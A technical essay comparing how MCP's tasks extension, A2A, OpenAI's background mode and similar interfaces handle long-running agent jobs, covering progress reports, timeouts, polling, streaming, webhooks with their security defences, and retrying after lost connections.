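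MCP's extension dropped task listing because many servers can't tell callers apart, but A2A includes `ListTasks` among its core operations. An A2A agent must authenticate every request according to the requirements on its card, and it may list only the tasks that the caller is allowed to see. A client can ask for all its tasks that are still working, or for those whose status has changed since a given time. A host that crashed before saving any task ID can therefore find its jobs again. The card's security fields are optional, though, so an agent that is open to everyone would also be unable to tell callers apart.

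While a task is running, the most important difference between A2A and the MCP extension is that an A2A client can send the task messages unprompted. For example, the programmer's agent could send "skip the performance tests" after an hour, though the receiving agent doesn't have to accept the message. In the MCP extension, a client can only answer the server's questions.

### Background jobs at model providers

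A single answer from a model can also take longer than a connection lasts. For such cases, OpenAI's Responses API, which developers use to send prompts to its models, has a background mode. The developer adds `background: true` to the request and gets back a response object with an ID and a status. The program then fetches the object by its ID until the status is no longer `queued` or `in_progress`, at which point it is final. OpenAI's Python example fetches the object every two seconds.

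There is no status for a model that is waiting for an answer. If the model needs to ask something, it has to end the response with the question, and the developer has to start another response with the reply. If the developer also sets `stream` to true, the text arrives as the model writes it. The model keeps working if the streaming connection breaks, whereas closing the connection of an ordinary request cancels the request.

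How long a result remains available depends on the customer's data agreement. Projects with zero data retention can use background mode, but OpenAI stores the response for only about ten minutes so that the program can collect it. The same limit applies to projects under Modified Abuse Monitoring unless the developer explicitly sets `store` to true. Ordinary requests in Modified Abuse Monitoring projects get standard retention when `store` is left out, so a developer who switches an existing request to background mode without setting `store` to true can lose results. OpenAI doesn't specify when the ten minutes begin, but presumably they start when the response ends, since otherwise a longer job would expire before it finished.

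In OpenAI's API, clients can cancel a response by ID only if it runs in the background. The cancelled response shown in OpenAI's reference still contains partial output, the opening lines of a poem, while a cancelled MCP task has no field for partial results.

The statuses may be less reliable than the documentation suggests. Jha (2025), a user on Microsoft's support forum, cancelled a background request within a second and saw the status `cancelled`, but a few minutes later found the same response `completed` with its full text. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Background mode requests stuck in 'queued' forever*, several users describe jobs that never left the queue, and one saw jobs wait, start and then fail. These accounts are unverified and don't show how often such failures happen. A program that polls until the status changes needs its own time limit, or it might poll indefinitely.

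Aleph Alpha, a German provider, has a similar feature with the same `background` field, and its documentation shows how to use it through OpenAI's Python library. According to Aleph Alpha's *Async Jobs*, the server replies with HTTP status 202 and a request ID that begins with `req_`. The program polls with that ID, and the finished response contains a second, permanent ID that begins with `resp_`. A program that needs the response later should also save the second ID, though a permanent ID doesn't necessarily mean that Aleph Alpha keeps the text permanently.

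These interfaces are narrower than either protocol. Each covers one model response from one provider, and another company's agent can't discover or use it without code written for that provider. A server or agent is more likely to use one to carry out a task, starting a background job and reporting on it to its own client.

### A research tool that asks questions

OpenAI lists Deep Research, its product for long investigations, among its agents. Suppose a company offers a similar service that spends an hour on a report. A city official asks it how other cities regulate electric scooters, and after 25 minutes the service asks whether to include privately owned scooters.

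This works as an MCP tool with the tasks extension. The official's AI application calls `deep_research`, gets a task, shows her a form with the question and sends back her choice. She gets the report when all of it is done, and can't read finished chapters before then. If she decides after 40 minutes that she only cares about parking, the client can't send that change to the running task. It can only wait, or cancel and start again.

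As an A2A agent, the service could return this task when the client checks on it. The values are invented.

```json
{
  "id": "task-scooters-1",
  "contextId": "ctx-city-hall",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:25:00.000Z",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-7",
      "contextId": "ctx-city-hall",
      "taskId": "task-scooters-1",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
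      "parts": [
        { "text": "Should the report also cover privately owned scooters?" }
      ]
    }
  },
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "artifactId": "chapter-1",
      "name": "Rental permits",
      "parts": [ { "text": "Most of the cities in this comparison..." } ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The official can already read the chapter on permits. She can answer the question, add that parking matters most, and ask the next day for a longer second chapter in the same context. But she may not see the question, because the client may be another agent. A2A gives every client message the role `ROLE_USER`, whether a person or a model wrote it, so the research agent can't tell from the role who decided about the private scooters. An MCP elicitation, by contrast, is meant for the user, although the server still has to trust the host to ask her.

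If the service runs on OpenAI's background mode, the hour's work takes at least two responses, because the first has to end with the question. The service's own task record links them. In a project with zero data retention, OpenAI would delete the first response after about ten minutes, so if the official takes half an hour to reply, the service must have saved the research itself.

MCP can handle both the hour of work and the question, so neither makes this service an agent. The choice of protocol depends more on whether the caller will want to change the goal during the work, use unfinished results or build on the finished ones. An MCP server could support these by returning a research ID and offering further tools, such as one to add an instruction and one to revise a chapter, but that would be the split-tool workaround again, with the same drawbacks. The MCP task is simpler for a report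 that the official orders once and reads at the end. If she expects to spend an afternoon questioning the report and asking for changes, A2A fits better, provided the agent accepts messages while it works.

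## What progress reports tell the caller

Partway through a two-hour test run, the programmer will want to know how it is going. In MCP, the server can send progress notifications while an ordinary call is open. Once a call has become a task, the client reads the task's record instead, which has no progress number in version 2026-07-28.

### From token to notification

If the server runs the suite as an ordinary call, a client that wants progress reports adds a progress token to the request's metadata. The token can be any string or integer that no other open request is using, according to Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026), which covers version 2026-07-28. The server copies the token into each notification so that the client can match the notification to the call. Developers rarely handle the token themselves. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol features*, version 1 of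 the TypeScript kit, which supports protocol versions up to 2025-11-25, assigns one whenever the developer supplies a function to receive progress.

Half an hour into the run, the client might receive this notification (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/progress",
  "params": {
    "progressToken": "suite-1",
    "progress": 1053,
    "total": 4212,
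    "message": "1053 of 4212 tests run"
  }
}
```

The total and the message are optional, and so are the notifications, because a server may ignore the token. A server that does report progress may send notifications at any frequency, but the progress value must rise with each one, and the notifications must stop when the request completes.

The progress value has no unit. The server's author decides whether to count tests, files or steps, and none of these necessarily matches the time left. If 3,900 of the 4,212 tests are quick unit tests that finish in forty minutes, the progress bar stands at 93% with eighty minutes left. The server may also raise the total if it discovers another thousand tests, and the bar then moves backwards even though the value has gone up.

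A progress report that reaches the total doesn't mean the call has finished. An example tool in the TypeScript kit's documentation counts to a given number and sends each notification before that step's wait of a tenth of a second. If a four-stage test suite followed the same pattern, the client would receive "4 of 4" when the last stage began.

### Alive, advancing, going well

A caller may want to know whether the server is alive, whether the work is advancing, and whether it is going well. Progress reports give different evidence about each, as three jobs that ran into problems show.

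| Job | Is the server alive? | Is the work advancing? | Is the work going well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in a retry loop | Yes, if it reports each attempt | No, but a count of attempts keeps rising | No, and only a message about the retries would reveal it |
| At 80 of 100 for an hour | Unclear | Unclear, since the last part may be slow | Unclear |
| Fast, on the wrong input | Yes | Yes | No, and every report looks normal |

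Suppose the integration tests can't reach the staging database, and the server tries again every 25 seconds. If the server reports progress after each attempt, the client receives a higher value every 25 seconds, which satisfies the protocol, and the job looks busy. If it reports progress only after each finished test, the notifications stop, and the job looks as if it is running one slow test.

The protocol requires each progress value to be higher than the last, so if a job has shown 80 of 100 for an hour, either the server has sent no notifications in that time or it is sending values such as 80.01 and 80.02, which the host rounds to 80. These small increases aren't necessarily dishonest. Some clients give up on a call that goes quiet, so the server's author may be sending them to keep the call open.

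The third job is the most worrying because the model requested the branch release-3 when the programmer meant release-4. The server runs the tests quickly and reports on them accurately, but it can't detect the mistake because release-3 is a valid branch. A progress notification doesn't repeat the call's arguments, so the mistake shows only if the server's author put the branch name in the message and somebody reads it. The programmer might end up with a clean result for code she wasn't about to ship.

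Progress reports are decent evidence that the server is alive, weak evidence that the work is advancing, and almost no evidence that it is going well. Even as evidence that the server is alive, they have limits, because a server can send notifications from a timer while the part doing the work hangs. A healthy server can also seem silent, because a proxy may hold back messages and deliver them in a batch. Version 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol recommends that servers send a header asking proxies not to do this.

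Earlier versions also had a direct check called ping, a request that either side could send and the other answered automatically. It showed only that the process could still reply. Version 2026-07-28 removed ping, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. A client can still send some other small request, but on a service with many machines, the reply may come from one that isn't running the tests.

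### How progress extends a timeout

The Model Context Protocol lets a client restart its timeout at each progress notification, up to a maximum, because a notification "implies that work is actually happening". The rule already appeared in nearly the same words in version 2025-03-26 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Take a client with a timeout of 60 seconds and a maximum of 150 minutes, and a server that normally reports every 25 seconds. The client stops waiting at whichever comes first:

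- 60 seconds after the last report (or after the start, if there has been none)
- 150 minutes after the start

A healthy two-hour run gets through, because the server never stays quiet for a full minute. The other cases turn out differently:

- The server hangs just after a report at minute 10. The client gives up at minute 11. With a single fixed timeout of 150 minutes, it could have waited another 139.
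- One integration test runs for 70 seconds without a report, starting at minute 30. The client gives up at minute 31, ten seconds before the test ends, although nothing is wrong.
- The server enters the retry loop at minute 50 and reports every attempt. The client gives up at minute 150, after about 240 failed attempts.

The short timeout quickly detects a job that has stopped reporting, but not one that keeps reporting without making progress. Only the maximum timeout ends that job, and the maximum must be longer than the longest legitimate run. Over HTTP in version 2026-07-28, a timeout that fires while the tests are still running properly also cancels them.

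Under the rule, a client "may" restart the clock and "should" have a maximum, but neither is strictly required. A server developer therefore can't count on progress reports to keep a call open. *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress*, filed by a Cursor user, describes a client that apparently didn't restart its clock.

The opposite mistake is to restart the timeout with each progress report and set no maximum. The TypeScript kit's documentation for version 1 shows a call with a 30-second timeout that restarts on progress. The example omits the separate setting for a maximum, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Type Alias RequestOptions*, a call without that setting has no maximum. A client built from that example would wait forever for a server that reported a failed attempt every 25 seconds.

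Strands Agents, a kit for building agents, sets both limits by default. Each request during a task has a 60-second limit, which progress reports extend, and the automatic handling of the whole task has a 300-second limit. With these defaults, the caller would stop waiting for the two-hour suite after five minutes even if the suite was running normally, so the developer has to raise the overall limit for each long job.

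### What a task offers instead

The experimental tasks of version 2025-11-25 did support progress. Under Model Context Protocol's *Progress* for that version, the token from the original call stayed valid after the server returned the task, and the server could keep sending notifications with it until the task reached a terminal status. The original response had already ended by then, so the notifications had to be sent another way. Clients were supposed to expect messages about a task on any open stream, including one they had opened separately to listen to the server.

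Version 2026-07-28 removed that separate stream. Its replacement, which a client opens to hear about changes, may not carry progress notifications, so they can travel only on the response stream of the request they belong to. When a server returns a task, that request is complete, usually within a second, and its stream closes. The tasks extension also explicitly forbids progress notifications, and it forbids log messages, which could otherwise have shown the test output as it appeared.

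A server's author now has to choose between an ordinary call and a task. An ordinary call can report a running count but needs the connection to stay open. A task survives a lost connection, but while it is working the client gets only its status, an optional status message and the time of its last update. The task is clearly better for a two-hour suite, and the ordinary call is probably better for a forty-second file conversion.

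A server could combine the two by holding the call open for half a minute, reporting progress, and returning a task only if the work hasn't finished by then. In the official C# kit, however, an ordinary tool method can't switch to a task once it has started, so the developer has to write a lower-level handler. Model Context Protocol lists this among the kit's limitations.

As tasks, all three troubled jobs have the status `working`, which means little more than that the server's record lists the request as unfinished. If the record is in a shared database, any machine can read it and reply, even if the machine that was running the tests has died. The C# kit's guard against stuck tasks doesn't help here, because it covers only tasks that wait for input. As a last resort, a client may treat a task as unusable once its time to live has passed. In the earlier example that was four hours, so a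 run that died at 09:05 could still be listed as `working` until 13:00. If the server sets no limit, the client has no such cutoff.

The time of the last update would be more useful if the specification defined what counts as an update. A healthy run can look frozen for an hour if the server changes the time only when the status changes, and a hung run can look active if the server refreshes it on a timer. The sample exchange in *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) doesn't clarify this, because the time stays the same as the task goes from working to waiting for input, back to working and then to completed. The values are presumably placeholders.

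The only remaining place to report progress is the status message. Model Context Protocol's official introduction lists "progress visibility" among the benefits of tasks, and the protocol expects servers that process large batches to report progress in these messages. A server could write "1053 of 4212 tests run", which a person can read as easily as a progress bar, but software would have to extract the numbers from the text. The protocol also doesn't require servers to send a message, update it or follow a format.

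A free-text message such as "Cannot reach the staging database, attempt 9" explains the retry loop better than a number that must always rise. When a task fails because of a protocol error, servers should also include a diagnosis in the message. The message of a working task should probably include the current step, the time that step began, and the input being processed. Seeing the input would give the programmer a chance to notice release-3.

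### The server writes every report

The server supplies the progress value, the total, the status, the message and the time of the last update, and neither the protocol nor the client checks them against the work. The usual risk is that the server's developer counted the wrong thing. But a server could also be written to hide a problem by sending a steadily rising number, and the client would treat that number the same as an accurate one.

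Someone who needs better evidence than a progress report has to look at the work itself. For the test suite, that could be the build system's log page or a separate read-only tool that fetches the latest test output. An A2A agent's early artifacts also help, since a chapter the city official can read is better evidence than a message that the chapter is done.

Version 2026-07-28 deprecates the protocol's own log messages and points developers of remote servers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. The same release documents how a request can carry a trace identifier, which lets engineers connect the client's records of a call with the server's. A trace could show the same database connection failing every 25 seconds while the progress value rose. The programmer waiting for her tests would see this only if her host or a colleague with access to the traces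 showed it to her.

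## Polling, streaming and webhooks

A status message such as "Cannot reach the staging database, attempt 9" helps the programmer only once it reaches her host. A host that polls asks the server for the task's state repeatedly. A host that streams keeps a connection open, and the server sends updates over it. With a webhook, the host gives the server a URL, and the server sends an HTTP request there when something changes.

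| | Polling | Streaming | Webhook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who connects | The caller, for every question | The caller, once | The server, for every message |
| Who must be reachable | The server | The server | The server and the webhook address |
| Who holds state | The server keeps the task, the caller its ID | The same, and both hold a connection open | The same, and the server stores the caller's address and credentials |
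| After a lost message | The next poll makes up for it | The caller must notice the break, reconnect and fetch the task | The server must send again, or the caller must fetch the task |

The choice often depends on whether a server can reach the client. A laptop on a home network, for example, can send requests to almost any server but can receive them from almost none. The IETF, the Internet's standards body, faced the same problem when delivering messages about security events, such as a stolen password. *Poll-Based SET Delivery Using HTTP* (2020) requires the recipient only to make outbound HTTP requests, while the sender has to host an address that the recipient can reach. A separate IETF standard covers push, and the IETF acknowledges that in some settings only one of the two will work.

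### How often to poll

In the tasks extension to MCP version 2026-07-28, the server can suggest a polling interval, `pollIntervalMs`, and may change it while the task runs. Clients should respect the suggestion. If a client polls more often, the server may rate-limit it, although Chang and McCaffrey define no error code for this. Over HTTP, a server would presumably return status 429, "Too Many Requests". An A2A task has no field for a polling interval, so the client has to choose the interval itself.

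A client that polls the two-hour test suite every 5 seconds sends 1,440 requests. If the job's end time is unrelated to the polling schedule, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between two polls, so the client learns of it half an interval late on average and a full interval late at most.

| Interval | Polls in two hours | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1,440 | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
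| 30 seconds | 240 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 120 | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 24 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |

In every row, the number of polls times the average delay is 3,600 seconds, half the length of the job, so halving the delay always doubles the requests. The programmer won't mind an extra 30 seconds after a two-hour job, but the load may matter to the server's operator. Ten thousand running tasks produce 2,000 polls a second at the 5-second interval and about 167 at the 60-second interval. A host can't combine polls for several tasks, because each `tasks/get` names only one.

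A server can reduce polling by basing the suggested interval on how long a job usually takes. Suppose the suite never takes less than 100 minutes. The server suggests a five-minute interval for the first 100 minutes, which results in 20 polls, and a ten-second interval for the last twenty, which results in 120. The client receives the result an average of five seconds after the suite finishes, using 140 polls instead of the 720 needed at a fixed ten-second interval.

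The drawback is that the server can change its suggested polling interval only when the client next polls. If the suite stops at minute 40 to ask about the staging database, the host could take five minutes to see the question. A server that expects to ask a question should suggest a short interval beforehand.

Polling also returns only the current state. If the status message changes to "Cannot reach the staging database" and back to "Running integration tests" between two polls, the client never receives the database message.

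### Streams in MCP

Version 2026-07-28 has one method for long-lived news, `subscriptions/listen`. According to Model Context Protocol, it replaces both the older method for subscribing to resources and the separate stream that a client could open with an HTTP GET request. The client lists the kinds of news it wants, and the server must not send any other kind. The core protocol offers changes to the lists of tools, prompts and resources, and changes to particular resources. The tasks extension adds a list of task IDs, so a client that wants news of the test suite sends this:

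```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "subscriptions/listen",
  "params": {
    "notifications": {
      "taskIds": ["c41f0a7e-52d8-4b1e-9a36-7d20e8f5b913"]
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "extensions": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server's first message on the stream lists the task IDs it agrees to send updates for. If the suite's ID is missing from that list, the client has to poll. Otherwise the server sends a `notifications/tasks` message when it has an update. Each message contains the complete task, as `tasks/get` would have returned it at that moment, so a client that misses some messages can catch up from the next one. The last message includes the test results.

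A short task may end after the server returns its ID but before the client's subscription takes effect. The extension doesn't require the server to send the current state when the stream opens, so a client that relies only on the stream could wait forever. The client should send one `tasks/get` after the server acknowledges the subscription, and only then rely on the stream.

The main risk to an open stream, as with an ordinary call's stream, is that the connection will drop when no data is sent. The server can keep it open with the same comment lines, but Model Context Protocol sets no interval for them, so a client can't know how long to wait without data before treating the connection as dead.

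Losing this stream does less harm than losing an ordinary tool call's stream, because it cancels only the subscription and the tests keep running. But according to the documentation for the official Model Context Protocol Python SDK, the server doesn't queue events for a disconnected client, so the client has to listen again and fetch whatever it depends on.

According to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions*, the Python SDK's `listen()` function raises a `SubscriptionLost` error after an abrupt disconnection and leaves the developer to reconnect. The function has arguments for tools, prompts and resources but none for task IDs, so a developer who wants task updates in Python would have to build the request some other way.

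When a service runs on many machines, the machine that holds the stream also needs a way to get task updates from the others, such as a shared database or a message queue. The header that routes a poll to the right machine doesn't solve this, because the rule for that header doesn't cover listening, and one listen request can name tasks on several machines. This problem may be one reason the extension leaves notifications optional.

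The Model Context Protocol's introduction to tasks makes polling the default but allows clients to rely on notifications where a server supports them. That goes a little too far, because a dead connection can look open for a long time. A client can protect itself by also polling at long intervals while the stream is open. Polling every five minutes adds 24 requests to the two-hour run and limits the delay from a silent break to five minutes.

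### Streams in A2A

An A2A client can start a task and open a stream with one request, `SendStreamingMessage`, if the agent's card declares support for streaming. The agent sends the task, then events that each report a status change or deliver all or part of an artifact. It closes the stream when the task reaches a terminal status. The city official could see each chapter of her scooter report as the research agent finishes it.

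These events contain only what has changed, unlike MCP's snapshots, so a client that misses one has incomplete information about the task. After a break, an A2A client calls `SubscribeToTask` with the task's ID (`tasks/resubscribe` in version 0.3), and the agent must begin the new stream with the task in its current state. The client therefore can't miss a change between fetching the task and subscribing to it, a gap that MCP leaves the client to handle.

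The snapshot restores the task's status and artifacts, but perhaps not every status message sent while the client was disconnected. If the task ended during that time, the agent returns an error when the client tries to resubscribe, and the client has to fetch the finished task with `GetTask`.

### Webhooks in A2A

MCP's tasks extension has no webhooks, but A2A does, and calls them push notifications. The client registers a configuration for a task, either with its first message or later through `CreateTaskPushNotificationConfig`. The configuration contains the address to call and, optionally, a token and authentication details for the agent to use. The agent then sends each event to that address as an HTTP POST, in the same format as on a stream, and the receiver confirms it with a success code.

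Under version 1.0, the agent must try to deliver each notification at least once. It may retry after a failure, and it may stop after several failures in a row. A client whose receiver was down for ten minutes could therefore miss the notification that a task has ended, so clients still need to call `GetTask` now and then.

Unlike polling, a webhook needs an address that accepts requests from the open Internet. Anyone who learns the address can send a forged message, such as one that marks the test run as completed with no failures. The A2A specification requires the agent to authenticate itself with the credentials in the configuration and requires the client to check them. Clients should also confirm that the message concerns a task they are expecting.

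An attacker who captures a genuine message can resend it. A replayed "input required" notice might show the official a question she answered an hour ago. A2A's documentation recommends signed tokens with an issue time, an expiry time and a unique ID, so that the receiver can reject old messages and recognise repeats. Receivers need to check for repeats anyway, because a retry can deliver a genuine message twice.

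Webhooks also put the agent at risk, because the caller chooses the address. A malicious caller can choose one inside the agent's own network, such as an administration page or the address from which cloud machines read their credentials. The agent would then send requests to a place the caller can't reach directly. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Under A2A, agents should validate webhook addresses and refuse private ones, but they aren't required to.

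A client can limit the harm from forged or replayed webhook messages by ignoring the contents of each message and fetching the task from the agent over its own authenticated connection. Such a message then causes one unnecessary request.

### What the MCP Events extension covers

MCP is getting webhooks too, through a separate extension called Events. MCP's official index lists the proposal, SEP-3415, as Final and created on 5 October 2026. According to MCP's client support table, some clients support poll, push and webhook delivery while others support only webhooks, and most of these implementations still follow the draft.

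Events seems to be meant for reporting what happens in systems outside MCP. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes it as "Subscriptions to events in upstream systems". *MCP Events* (Alexander, 2026), a design draft from February, has the same aim, and its examples include a new email, a Slack message and an incident in a monitoring service. In the draft, a server lists its event types and the delivery methods it supports for each. No method is compulsory, so a client and a server may have none in common.

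It is less certain whether Events will report changes in a task. The tasks extension already has its own notifications, and neither the official description nor the draft's examples include a task. But the same working group is responsible for both extensions and, under its Model Context Protocol charter, for the protocol side of task completion notices, which agents that supervise other agents depend on. An earlier charter traces this responsibility to Bansal and Chang, whose proposal left webhook notices of finished tasks for later.

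The draft lets servers define their own event types, so a server's author could fill the gap. The test server could offer an event named `test_suite.finished` whose data includes the task ID, and the client could then fetch the result. However, this would be one server's convention, with the same weakness as the split tools.

The draft handles lost messages with a cursor, a marker that the server attaches to each event to record its place in the sequence. The client stores the latest cursor and sends it back when reconnecting, and the server continues from there if it still has the history. The client then gets the intermediate events that polling a task skips. If the server passes events along without storing them, the client can't recover the ones it missed.

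For webhooks, the server holds the subscription only in memory and for a limited time. The client has to renew it before it expires, and renewing also restores it if the server lost it in a restart. The receiver should confirm an event only after storing or forwarding it, because the server won't resend a confirmed event.

Alexander also specifies the webhook defences in more detail than A2A does:

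- Against forgery, the server signs each message with a secret that it shares with the client. The signature covers the time and the whole body, so a change to either one shows.
- Against replay, receivers should reject a message more than five minutes old and use the event's ID to discard duplicates.
- Against calls to internal addresses, the server must check the address at every delivery, connect to exactly the address it checked, and never follow a redirect. A check at registration isn't enough, since an attacker can later point the same domain name at a private machine.

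The draft weakens the last defence by letting a server tell the subscriber why its deliveries failed, for example with the message "Webhook endpoint returned 403 Forbidden". If the address check ever let an internal address through, that message would show the attacker how the internal machine had responded.

The draft's pull request, *Add Events design sketch proposal* (pja-ant, 2026), had 25 commits while it was still open, so details such as the five-minute limit may have changed in the final text. "Final" is the proposal's status, not the extension's. Under MCP's current rules, an accepted proposal normally brings an extension to beta, where its maintainers may still make breaking changes. To become stable, the extension needs a further proposal and two independent implementations that work together.

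Early implementations cover only part of the draft. Smithery, a platform for MCP servers, supports webhooks but not polling or streaming, and it leaves out cursors. Events start "from now", so a consumer whose subscription has lapsed can't retrieve the ones it missed.

### A sleeping laptop, a serverless function and a firewall

Suppose the programmer starts the test suite at 09:00 and closes her laptop from 09:30 until noon. The tests need no approval this time and end at 11:00. If her host polls, its first request after noon returns the result, provided the host saved the task ID and the server still has the record. If it streams, the connection has probably dropped and the 11:00 notification has been lost. The host then has to detect the dropped connection, open a new stream and fetch the task, which amounts to polling once.

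A webhook can't reach the laptop even when it is awake, but it could reach a cloud service run by the host's maker, which could then message her phone at 11:00. This would matter more if the suite had stopped at 09:40 with a question about the staging database, because the laptop could not have shown her the question before noon. The service could also learn of the question by polling, so she benefits because the service is always running, whichever method it uses.

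A serverless client is code that a cloud provider starts for each piece of work and stops soon afterwards, so it can't easily hold a stream open for two hours. On a platform that stops every function after fifteen minutes, it would take eight functions in a row, each of which would have to reconnect and fetch the task. Polling works if a scheduler starts the function at intervals, but one start a minute adds up to 120 starts, nearly all of them while the tests are still running.

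Webhooks suit this client best, because the provider starts the function only when there is an update. An A2A agent keeps the webhook configuration while the task runs, so the function can stay off until a message arrives. Under the Events draft, the client would still need a scheduler to renew its subscription. If the subscription lasts 30 minutes, as in one of the draft's examples, and the client renews it every 25 minutes, a two-hour job needs four renewals instead of 120 polls. In both cases the function has to store the task ID and the webhook's secret in a database, because it keeps no state between runs.

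A client behind a company firewall can usually make outbound requests but not receive inbound ones. Polling works because it uses only outbound requests. Streaming also starts with an outbound request, but a company proxy may delay or cut the stream. Webhooks fail unless the company puts a relay on the public Internet. Alexander describes such a relay, which receives the webhooks and passes the events on to clients. The clients still have to poll the relay or hold a stream open to it, but it is nearer than the server that sends the webhooks.

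### Polling as the default

Of these methods, only polling worked for all three clients without a relay or a permanently running service, apart from the scheduler that wakes the serverless function. It also recovers from failures without special code, since the client can safely repeat a `tasks/get` if the network loses the reply. The server doesn't have to keep a record of which clients are interested in a task.

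A server that has to support unknown clients can't count on them supporting much more than polling. The A2A specification similarly recommends polling for simple integrations and for clients behind restrictive firewalls, streaming for interactive applications, and webhooks for communication between servers.

The first objection to polling is that it wastes requests. At the 30-second interval, it takes 240 requests to give the programmer one update, and an operator with thousands of clients has to handle all of their requests. The server can suggest a longer interval, but then results and questions reach every client later.

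The delay also adds up when agents call agents. If a planning agent polls a research agent, which polls a search agent, which polls a slow database, each once a minute, the planning agent learns that the database has finished after 90 seconds on average and three minutes at worst. With working streams or webhooks at each step, it would find out almost immediately. Polling delay is also large relative to short jobs. A client that polls every five seconds learns at second ten that an eight-second job is done.

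These objections are strongest where the caller is itself a server, as it often is in A2A, and there a webhook with an occasional `GetTask` works better. The objections are weaker for MCP's typical host, an application on the user's computer that waits for a few jobs at a time, and MCP's default seems right for it. The host can add a stream while the application is open, so that approval requests appear within a second or so, and keep polling slowly in case the stream fails.

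## Getting the result after a lost connection

A client that polls a task can poll again after a dropped connection. Until July 2026, an ordinary MCP tool call could also survive a dropped connection if it ran over HTTP and the server supported resumption. Version 2026-07-28 removed resumption, so a client that loses the connection during an ordinary call now has to start the call over.

### Resuming a stream before July 2026

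In version 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol, a server could give each event on a response stream an ID (*Transports*, 2025). If the connection broke, the client sent an HTTP GET request whose `Last-Event-ID` header contained the last ID it had received. The server could then resend the events the client had missed and continue the stream.

Suppose the two-hour test suite runs as an ordinary call with a progress notification every 25 seconds. The event IDs are invented.

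1. At 09:00 the client sends the call. The server opens a stream and sends an empty event with the ID `a-0`.
2. At 10:15, just after event `a-180`, the programmer's Wi-Fi drops. The tests keep running, because servers on this version should not treat a disconnect as a cancellation.
3. At 10:20 the client sends a GET request with `Last-Event-ID: a-180`. The server resends the twelve events from those five minutes and continues.
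4. At 11:00 the last event delivers the response to the original call.

The empty event gives the client an event ID, which it needs to resume if the connection breaks in the first 25 seconds. A server could also close the connection on purpose after sending an ID and set how many milliseconds the client had to wait before reconnecting. A two-hour call could then run over many short connections, which is similar to polling a task.

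Resumption was hard for servers to support. A server had to keep the messages it had sent, and it couldn't know when to discard them, because an SSE stream carries nothing back from the client. Event IDs had to be unique across all of a client's streams and were supposed to identify the stream, since the GET request didn't name the call. On a service with many machines, the client might reconnect to one that hadn't handled the call, so the operator needed shared storage for events or a load balancer that sent the client back to the right machine.

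Servers didn't have to support resumption, so a client couldn't count on it. It also didn't help if the server replied with a single JSON object, or if the client crashed without saving the last event ID.

### What version 2026-07-28 changed

In *Make MCP Stateless*, Hefner and Roth (2025) proposed dropping resumption. Under their design, a closed stream cancels the request, so there is nothing left to resume. They also argued that resumption would force servers to keep state for each request across connection failures, which contradicts a protocol of self-contained requests.

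Servers are now simpler. A client no longer loses its session when one machine fails, and developers no longer have to write code that creates, tracks and cleans up state for each client, which Hefner and Roth call a common source of bugs and memory leaks. Most of these gains come from removing the handshake and sessions, but removing resumption also means servers no longer have to keep a log of sent messages.

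If the connection breaks, the caller loses the work in progress, and Model Context Protocol requires the client to send the call again as a new request with a new ID. This leads to repeated work on long calls and mobile networks, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* points out.

A simple model shows how fast that price rises. Suppose connections break at random, λ times an hour on average, and the client notices each break and restarts the call immediately. A call that needs T hours without a break then takes (e^(λT) − 1)/λ hours on average. With one break an hour:

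| Length of the call | Average time to get the result |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 2 hours | 6 hours 23 minutes |

A laptop that someone carries between meetings might have a connection poor enough to break once an hour. Such breaks hardly matter for short calls, which are the majority, but they make a two-hour call impractical.

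Hefner and Roth say that work needing durability must use tasks. A server that offers tasks still has to store state, but only for the calls that need it, and it can store the latest state and the result instead of every message. This seems better for servers than resumption was. But tasks are an optional extension, and a host can't receive a task unless it declares support for the extension. Without that support, a long call has less protection against a lost connection under version 2026-07-28 than it could have had under 2025-11-25.

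### When sending a call again does harm

After a lost connection, the client doesn't know how far the server got. The request may never have arrived, the server may have done only part of the work, or it may have finished but its reply was lost. The table shows the combined effect of the original call and one repeat. The migration in the last column converts prices from euros to cents by multiplying each one by 100.

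| When the connection broke | Search | Payment of $40 | Price migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request arrived | One search | $40 paid | Correct prices |
| During the work | One search and part of another | $40 or $80 paid | Some prices may be 100 times too high |
| After the work, before the reply | Two searches | $80 paid | Every price is 100 times too high |

Repeating the search only wastes a little computing time, while repeating the payment or the migration can do real damage. The server should stop work when it detects the closed stream, but stopping doesn't reverse a payment already made.

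A request is idempotent if sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. The search is idempotent, and so is a migration that writes the prices in cents to a new column and leaves the old one alone, because a second run writes the same numbers. "Multiply by 100" and "pay $40" are not idempotent.

The usual way to make such a request safe to repeat is an idempotency key. The caller picks a random value before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. The server saves the key together with the outcome, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the saved outcome instead of paying again. To make a second payment intentionally, the caller picks a new key. The server has to save the key and do the work as one step, since a crash between the two would make repeating the request unsafe again.

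MCP's tasks extension has no field for such a key, and the request ID can't serve as one because it changes with each attempt. A tool's author can add the key as an ordinary argument, but then the model fills it in. The key stays the same if the host resends the call, but the model may generate a new one if it calls the tool again. A key based on the work itself is safer where one exists. For example, a migration's name is the same however often the model calls the tool, so the server can reject a migration it has already applied.

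### Asking again with the task ID

If the server returns a task, the client doesn't have to repeat the call, because it can resume polling with the task ID that Chang and McCaffrey advise it to save. In practice, the host needs to save a few more things with the ID:

- the server's address and the user's account there, so that it asks the right server as the right person
- the conversation and tool call that the result belongs to
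- the keys of any questions the user has already answered, so that it doesn't show them again

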